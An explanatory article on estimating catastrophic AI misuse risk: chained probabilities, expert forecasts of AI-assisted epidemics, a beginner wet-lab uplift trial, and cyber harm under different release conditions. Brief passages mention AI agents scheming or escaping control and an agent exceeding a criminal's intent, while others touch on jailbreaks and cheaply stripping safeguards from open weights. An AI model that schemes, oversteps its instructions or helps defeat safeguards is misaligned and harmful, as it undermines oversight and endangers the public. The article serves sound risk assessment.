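# How deployment choices and actor intentions affect the probability of catastrophic AI outcomes

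## What is possible, what is likely, and what lies between them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that an AI system contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as a deliberate epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power supply. AI companies test their models for such risks before releasing them, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have written rules about them. Much of the debate is about what the models can do, but saying that a model could help someone cause mass deaths is a much weaker claim than saying that it probably will. For the stronger claim to be true, someone has to want the deaths and try to cause them, get access to the model, and get past its developer's safeguards. The parts of the attack that AI does not perform also have to work, and doctors, police or network engineers have to respond too late or do too little.

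The US AI Safety Institute told developers in draft guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that misuse risk depends partly on the model and partly on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious people, and on how well society defends itself. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, similarly describes getting information out of a model as one small step on the long path to a biological attack, with technical, operational and motivational barriers along the rest of the path.

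### The basic terms

A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone makes a full effort to get it to perform. Testers seldom make quite that much effort, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test result as a lower bound. NIST warns of the reverse problem, in which an inexpensive test may suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions. Both warnings can apply to the same model, which may be more capable than its score suggests and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

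*Uplift* is how much further an actor, such as a beginner, gets with a model than with the other tools and information available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two experiments that show how much uplift depends on the task. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest gains in intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of biological tasks on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

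Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a novice's uplift against the tools available in 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A new model might show large uplift on either measure but almost none over a rival that anyone can already download. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, so its baseline includes that rival.

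The *release condition* is the terms of access to a model. A company may keep the model for internal use, offer it to vetted users, run it as a public service with or without filters, or publish its weights, the parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run and modify it. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes harmful use harder or easier to detect, such as refusals trained into the model, automated filters, monitoring or identity checks. A *threat actor* is a person, group or state that might cause harm deliberately. Analysts describe threat actors by their motive, skill and resources. The *base rate* is how often an event happens, or how often experts estimate it happens, before accounting for the new factor.

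### The chain of probabilities

A short formal version of the argument has three links: the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if someone does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take this formula from earlier work and argue for splitting it into finer steps. For a single group over a single year, a version with five links looks like this:

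P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(remaining steps succeed) × P(response fails)

Each link after the attempt is a conditional probability, the chance that the step happens given that all the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how these probabilities multiply.

| Link | Restricted model | Open access, no safeguards | Several links rise |
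|---|---|---|---|
| The group makes a serious attempt | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| It reaches the model | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| The remaining steps succeed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| The response fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Product** | **1 in 2 million** | **1 in 200,000** | **about 1 in 6,700** |

Removing every restriction on the model makes the catastrophe ten times as likely, but it is still very unlikely. In the middle column, the release does not change the group's one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the remaining steps right, and multiplying by a factor that small keeps the overall probability low.

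In the last column, the model also coaches the group through some of the practical work, and the better chance of success makes the group three times as likely to try. The probability is now 300 times its starting value. Even modest changes compound, so doubling the probability of each of the five links raises the product 32-fold.

The probabilities of the links in the chain tend to rise together. Publishing a model's weights both opens access and weakens safeguards, since users can modify what they download. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. A better model may also help at several steps of the same attack. Murray and colleagues add that more people would probably try as the chance of success rises, though their calculations leave this connection out.

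The chain can also make a disaster look too unlikely, because each added step shrinks the product. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that an attacker could skip, and steps that would fail for a reason they have already counted. For simplicity, they also assign zero probability to routes that nobody thought of, and they acknowledge doing so. The product is an estimate for the described route only. It does not cover a group that fails to gain access to the model and carries on with other tools, so calculating marginal risk requires estimating that group's chances without the model and subtracting them.

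Safeguards can fail because they are switched off, as well as because attackers defeat them. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. These are smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company left these filters off for contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An estimate of how often attackers defeat a filter would not include this kind of failure.

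Defenders can intervene at any step in the chain leading to an attack. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four layers of defence against a biological attack: controls on information, controls on materials such as synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and a fast response that identifies the attacker. The last layer also affects the start of the chain, because people who expect to be caught may never try. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with its own weapons programme.

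### Why the number of actors matters

A tiny probability for one group can still be a large probability for the world. If N actors each have the same chance p of success, and their fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 500 actors, the chance of at least one success is about 39%. Halving the number of actors therefore halves the expected number of successes, from one to 0.5, but reduces the chance of any success by less than half.

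Keeping all 1,000 actors but halving each one's chance of success also gives about 39%. A vetting scheme that excludes half the attackers therefore reduces the risk about as much as a filter that halves every attacker's chance, provided the excluded attackers are typical. If the scheme excludes only the clumsy ones, it reduces the risk less.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor separately, because a model might both draw in new attackers and let each attacker make more attempts. *Expected harm* is the total number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success causes. It depends on release conditions as well as capability, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also stresses.

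The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 1,000 actors rely on one method, perhaps the same jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), and that this method has a 10% chance of working. If it works, each actor has a 1% chance of success, and if it does not, nobody succeeds. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of successes is still one, however, so when the method does work, about ten attacks succeed in the same year, and hospitals or network defenders have to deal with all of them.

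Actors also react to each other. A first success may inspire imitators, or it may frighten governments into closing the route. People can also join forces, which lowers N and raises p. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into working capacity more readily than lone actors, because groups pool skills and equipment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) deals with part of the problem by tying the estimate for every step to the AI's benchmark scores, since a better AI improves the odds at many steps at once. The figure of 1,000 is also made up. N should be the number of people who would really try, and the record of terrorism is better evidence of that number than any test of a model.

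### Four kinds of intention

The chain above begins with an attempt, so it fits the case of an attacker who wants mass death. Such people are presumably rare, which makes the first step unlikely. Their intention makes some of the later steps more likely, because they will look for ways around a safeguard, try again after a failure and choose targets with damage in mind. But they also need every difficult step to work. Their skill and position matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, while states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable.

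Other people intend limited harm but lose control of it. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which state-backed hackers release a virus against one enemy's financial system. It spreads through connected AI systems into commerce, healthcare and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. More people want revenge or a ransom than want a global collapse, so attempts at limited harm are more likely, and the attacker only has to succeed at something fairly ordinary. Whether this becomes a catastrophe depends on how far the damage spreads and how quickly anyone contains it.

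Recklessness can mean that a laboratory carries on despite knowing its containment is poor, or that a company gives an AI agent more power than it can supervise. The people involved usually have legitimate access and their requests look like ordinary work, so identity checks and filters for malicious requests catch very little of it. The probability of a catastrophe from recklessness depends mainly on the amount of risky work and the pressure to cut corners.

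When nobody intends harm, there are no attempts to count, so the first link becomes exposure, meaning how often and for how long a system runs where a mistake could do serious damage. The harm may come from human error or from an AI system that acts against its instructions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates how a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, might handle this. Its case for a company called RobotCorp allows harm without human malice a probability of less than 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming by AI agents. These figures are upper limits that the argument has to justify, not measurements. Murray and colleagues point out that the usual comparison with a world without AI is also unavailable here, since no AI system could escape control in such a world.

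Writers define "misuse" differently. Martin uses the word for any catastrophe in which human decisions are the main cause, including wars between states. NIST limits it to deliberate harm, excluding accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harmful goals supplied by a user from an AI system's own departure from its intended goals, but allows that both may be present. For example, a criminal's AI agent might go further than the criminal wanted.

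### Two opposite errors

Evidence that a catastrophe is possible does not show that it is likely. People confuse the two because capability is the part of the risk they can test. Guerra at RAND says that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. People then treat a striking result for one part as evidence of the whole risk. NIST reminds developers that attackers may already have tools that suit them better, and that controls on physical materials may affect the outcome more than the model does. Anthropic's policy separates the two questions. Its weapons thresholds describe what a model could do for an actor, and it also recommends that developers make a strong case that such actors will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

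The opposite error is to infer that an event is unlikely because it has not happened yet. Murray and colleagues say that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but such a bound can be loose. If an event has a 14% chance of happening each year, there is still about a one in twenty chance that it will not happen in twenty years, so twenty quiet years cannot firmly exclude a yearly chance just below 14%. If only the last three years are relevant, because earlier attackers had no capable models, the same reasoning cannot exclude a yearly chance of just over 60%. The true figure need not be anywhere near that high, but a short record by itself hardly constrains it, so any confidence has to come from evidence about the steps that lead to an attack.

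The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, avoids both errors. It warns about risks that "have not yet materialized", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also finds that AI can lower some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, but that substantial uncertainty remains about the effect on real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

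### How bad is catastrophic?

The threshold for catastrophe varies widely. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law on advanced AI, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses a similar threshold in the framework it wrote to comply with such laws. For its own purposes, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher one of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gives no number and refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Martin considers only existential catastrophe, the irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential.

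A forecaster could accept every fact in a scenario and still give very different probabilities under these definitions. California's lawmakers also exclude some types of risk, including those from lawful federal government activity and from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. Here "catastrophic" means harm roughly as large as OpenAI's higher threshold, and any estimate based on a different threshold should be given with that threshold.

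Developers have been more willing to quantify severity than probability. xAI, which makes the Grok models, focuses on requests that carry a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 0% on the criterion that a risk limit should combine numbers for severity and probability, because "non-trivial" could mean almost anything. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues use as a comparison, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

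## An expert forecast of AI-assisted epidemics, with and without safeguards

There have been too few biological attacks to measure the links in a chain like the one above, so most estimates come from asking experts. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do, and with certain safeguards in place.

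The median expert forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards.

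The formula for many independent actors also works for independent years, so a constant yearly risk of p gives a ten-year risk of 1 − (1 − p)^10.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

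The ten-year figures are only illustrations, because the experts forecast a single year, and models, vaccines and safeguards will all change over a decade. The figures also treat the years as independent, which they are not for a forecaster who is unsure how hard such attacks are. For example, a forecaster might arrive at a yearly risk of 1.5% by giving a 10% chance that attacks have become easy, with a yearly risk of 15%, and a 90% chance that they remain practically impossible. This forecaster's ten-year estimate would be about 8%, not 14%.

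The influenza assumption produced a lower forecast (1.25%) than the virology test (1.5%), which is odd because a world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than one in which AI does well on written questions. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign of much broader progress in AI, or perhaps people cannot distinguish so finely between small probabilities. Either way, the gap should carry little weight.

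The respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that estimates of a person's chance of making a virus in a laboratory spanned several orders of magnitude. Respondents split into two camps on whether anyone could already identify a virus that would cause an epidemic. The institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

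### What the safeguards were

The 0.4% forecast assumes two kinds of safeguards. Governments would require the most advanced models to stay proprietary, with unpublished weights, and companies would protect them against jailbreaks. The major economies would also require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the median forecast, these safeguards together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. They are not yet fully in place, since developers still publish the weights of capable models and DNA screening has large gaps.

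DNA companies make genetic material to order from sequences customers send. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic virus depends on such material, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, and a few companies and countries dominate the supply of the more complex pieces. Screening orders can therefore stop a buyer whether the buyer's advice came from a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

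IFP, a think tank, estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders for the risk to fall meaningfully. Partial coverage can work if buyers do not know which companies screen. Someone who picked a provider at random would then be screened four times out of five, and the prospect might deter them, but someone who knew which companies did not screen could avoid the checks entirely. IFP says that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved the necessary coverage, and that testers acting as attackers have repeatedly obtained hazardous sequences.

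Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that in the United States, executive orders from both Biden and Trump made federal funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. The condition doesn't cover purchases made without federal money, and the Belfer Center at Harvard recommends extending screening to private orders, with checks on who the customer is. A 2026 open letter cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) was still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Even if the law required screening, software that compares orders with a list of known dangers would probably miss agents that AI designs in future, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

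Experts disagree about how well DNA companies currently keep dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it. Righetti reports that the median expert in the institute's survey thought only about 10% of science graduates could obtain the genetic material for a dangerous virus, even without mandatory screening. A large group gave much higher figures, some citing unpublished tests. If that group is right, the barrier is weak today and a well-enforced screening law could help a great deal.

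### Models had already met the condition

The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and most expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The institute thinks models have probably also met a second of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

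TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. There is a respectable argument for reading the forecast that way. Take a forecaster who gives exactly the median answers, and let p be the chance that AI passes the test in time and q the risk if it does not. The baseline has to be an average of the two cases:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

Since q cannot be negative, p can be at most 20%. This forecaster thought an early pass was unlikely. Now that it has happened, the forecaster's numbers imply a risk of 1.5%.

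However, a conditional forecast describes what someone would believe after learning one fact and nothing else, and in 2025 people also learned how AI passed the test. A forecaster who imagined AI passing in 2031 may also have imagined better laboratory robots and far more capable assistants, but o3 passed without them. The early result could mean that the test was easier for AI than the experts assumed, not that attacks are easier than they assumed.

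The institute's later survey supports this more cautious reading. It took place after August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. However, the sample was different, and some respondents may not have known about the result. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again, which would be a more direct check.

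### A laboratory trial with beginners

The later survey accompanied an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. This is the randomised study of 153 people mentioned earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

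Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. They received no laboratory instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

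Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells: 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

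So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large effect on the average task unlikely.

The reasons for the weak effect may not last. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, the only task for which the team checked this. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.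 The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as setting up a laboratory and combining the steps.

Newer trials have found larger effects, but on written or computer-based work. One was the study in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate. In another, Anthropic's 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training made plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. They scored 0.64 with AI, compared with 0.37 for people who had only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. Experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question, so AI might well help them more than it helps beginners in the laboratory. As of mid-2026, no published laboratory trial seemed to have tested this.

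### Who predicted the trial best

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of the forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, both with and without AI.

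| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. This is not enough to conclude that virologists underestimate how hard their work is for other people. The superforecasters also wrongly expected AI to double the success rate.

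Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition covered outbreaks, including those from laboratory accidents, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

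These changes are small for such a surprising result, partly because causing an outbreak takes more than laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk then rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk of an outbreak. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier experts gave for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza.

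The forecasters do not expect anything like that soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. There is some reason to doubt this timing, because the original experts badly misjudged the virology test.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, has tried to work out what a result of this kind means for the risk of an attack. His model covers one threat, a "lone wolf" (here one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation) who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, their chance of making a virus in a laboratory, their chance of managing the rest of the operation undetected, the rate at which such people try, the chance that a release becomes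 an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. These are his central estimates for the first four:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could also manage the operation | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

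Multiplying the first three rows and adding up the groups gives a little under 100,000 people with the skill. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each number, give 89,000, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. Hardly any of these people have the motive. On the central estimates, someone with both the skill and the motive makes an attempt about once every 130 years. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths, so the yearly risk is about 0.15%. This is not directly comparable with the institute's 0.3%, which uses a death threshold ten times higher but also covers states, larger groups and accidents.

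He then supposes that a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus, and that a panel of security experts judges that it can help them produce a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti assumes that such an AI would also double PhDs' success rate in the laboratory, and that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try because their chance of success would be higher. The number of people with the skill grows elevenfold, to 981,000, while the yearly risk grows sevenfold, to about 1%. The risk grows more slowly because most of the newly capable people are in groups he considers less likely to try. On his central estimates, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI, and graduates account for about 60% of it afterwards.

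Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Both figures are averages over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions might die. Righetti argues that the increase meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but OpenAI's threshold describes how much harm an event would do, while his figure also weights that harm by the event's probability.

The Active Site trial provides no evidence that models had reached the first of these thresholds by mid-2025. Its results do not quite rule out a ten-point gain on its own tasks, since the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17% in the AI group. But Righetti's threshold requires a full influenza protocol, which is harder than the trial's separate, partly simplified tasks.

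The estimate of motive is the weakest part of the model. Righetti starts from databases of past plots and judges that, over 30 years, about two people with science degrees might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. That is about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. For comparison, he uses attempts to assassinate American presidents, which come to about 0.1 per million people a year. His figure for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two. Public records miss plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. They contain about eight American incidents involving ricin, a poison, this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such plans.

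Motive also matters because expected deaths depend on how many people try, multiplied by their chance of success. In Righetti's calculation, if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also attempted an attack each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. A trial of laboratory skill cannot detect a rise in attempts, which might come from a new ideology, a widely publicised attack or AI itself making the idea seem feasible.

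Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat lower than Righetti's. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement supports his estimates less than independent agreement would. Some of their ranges still did not overlap.

### How far to trust these forecasts

Nobody has ever seen a deliberate epidemic of this kind, so nobody can check whether people are good at predicting one. Waiting for results will not help much. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% a year gives a 97% chance of a decade without such an epidemic, and one who puts it at 1.5% gives an 86% chance. A decade without one would favour the first forecaster by only 1.13 to 1, and it would take about 90 years without one to favour that forecaster by three to one.

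The related questions that have been answered give little reassurance about the forecasters' accuracy. The experts thought AI would take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, and the later forecasters thought it would help beginners much more than it did. Because they underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in the other, there is no simple way to correct the forecasts of an epidemic. The forecasts moved closer together after the trial, but this doesn't settle whether they are accurate. Parry and colleagues had shown people each other's answers as well as the results, and people may have moved towards the group.

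The best reply is that companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and even doing nothing rests on a guess about the risk. Writing the guess down lets other people criticize it. Righetti's model, for example, shows that the number of trained people is fairly well known and that the big disagreements are about motive and whether known viruses would spread. Researchers can also use the written forecast to decide which trials to run. Active Site tested one of the assumptions behind the forecasts, and many of the forecasters changed their minds.

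Comparisons between forecasts may also be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. If the experts have overestimated the number of would-be attackers tenfold, both the 1.25% and the 0.4% are too high by about the same factor, and the safeguards still remove roughly two-thirds of the total risk. A mistake about whether the safeguards work would not cancel out, but people can test the safeguards without waiting for an epidemic, by trying to get past those on models and by placing test orders with DNA companies.

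## The expected harm of one cyber-capable model under five kinds of release

Unlike forecasts of epidemics, estimates of cyber risk can start from actual losses, because cyberattacks happen every day. Testers can also watch an AI model attempt a complete attack on a practice network. In July 2026, Wilber Sean Anterola and three co-authors combined these two kinds of evidence in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated how much one AI model, with its capability held fixed, would add to the world's annual damage from cybercrime under five release conditions.

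The estimates of expected harm range from $135.8 billion a year if the developer publishes the weights to less than $10 million if it keeps the model for internal use. Most of the inputs are the authors' own assumptions, and the authors warn against basing release decisions on the estimates. But the arithmetic is simple, so readers can change an assumption and see how much the estimates change.

### From cybercrime losses to added harm

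Anterola and colleagues apply the definition of expected harm given earlier to one kind of attack at a time:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a successful one. The same formula was tried on biological attacks, but no figure was given because none of the three numbers has been observed.

The calculation for cyberattacks starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime costs without AI. This figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with worldwide spending on security. Its 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, but that includes only losses that victims reported to it.

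Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals who attack in bulk (tier 1) to groups as capable as a state (tier 5). Only the total comes from data. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten kinds of attack so that the results would add up to that total.

The AI in the calculation is about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, this model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in six out of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues therefore give the extra attacks on large companies a 60% chance of success. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, they start from 50,000 attempts a year against large companies and assume that AI adds another 10%. At $4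 million per success, the added harm is

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Adding up all ten kinds gives the following totals for a model that anyone can use through a public service.

| Attackers | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Harm AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Stolen accounts, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
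| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Tier 5 | Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

The last two tiers add so little because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mostly draws less skilled people towards these difficult targets, where they fail at least 99% of the time.

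### The exposure multipliers

To get from a public service to other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure multiplier, s. A public service without filters has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier has five components:

s = (A × C × T × D) + L

A is the share of attackers who gain access, C is the share of the model's capability they can still use, T (throughput) is how much work they can put through it, and D is the chance that they escape detection. L is leakage, such as a stolen copy of the model. In an invented example, 10% of attackers get in, keep half of the capability, run half as many attacks and escape detection 40% of the time. The product of A, C, T and D is then 1%, and adding leakage of half a percentage point would bring the multiplier to 1.5%.

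| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

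In the table, publishing the weights doubles the harm in every tier because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety training and build it into automated attack tools. That is an argument for a multiplier above 1, but Anterola and colleagues cite no evidence for 2 or for any other number in the table.

It is also surprising that the filters supposedly stop 55% of the harm from state-level attackers but only 40% of the harm from petty criminals, since states are probably the best at getting past filters. The reason may be that a scam email looks much like any other email.

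### Trusted access, tier by tier

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Multiplying each tier's added harm by its multiplier gives the $0.32 billion.

| Attackers | Public service | Multiplier | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $26,400 million | 0.001 | $26.4 million |
| Tier 2 | $23,250 million | 0.005 | $116.3 million |
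| Tier 3 | $18,000 million | 0.009 | $162.0 million |
| Tier 4 | $237.5 million | 0.045 | $10.7 million |
| Tier 5 | $9.6 million | 0.090 | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | **$67,897 million** | | **$316.2 million** |

Trusted access cuts total expected harm by a factor of about 215, but cuts the harm from state-level (tier 5) attackers by a factor of only 11. Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1% of tier 1 attackers would gain access, while nearly all tier 5 attackers would, because states can use front companies, insiders or hijacked accounts.

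If leakage is zero, dividing 0.001 by the 1% share gives 0.1 for tier 1, and dividing 0.09 by the 100% share gives 0.09 for tier 5. The calculation therefore assumes that limits on capability and usage, together with detection, remove about nine-tenths of the harm from attackers who pass the vetting. That would be hard to achieve when the user is a foreign intelligence service with a convincing cover story.

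### The 1.5% target

Anterola and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable level of harm. If a release may add at most $1 billion a year, the highest permissible multiplier is

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.47%

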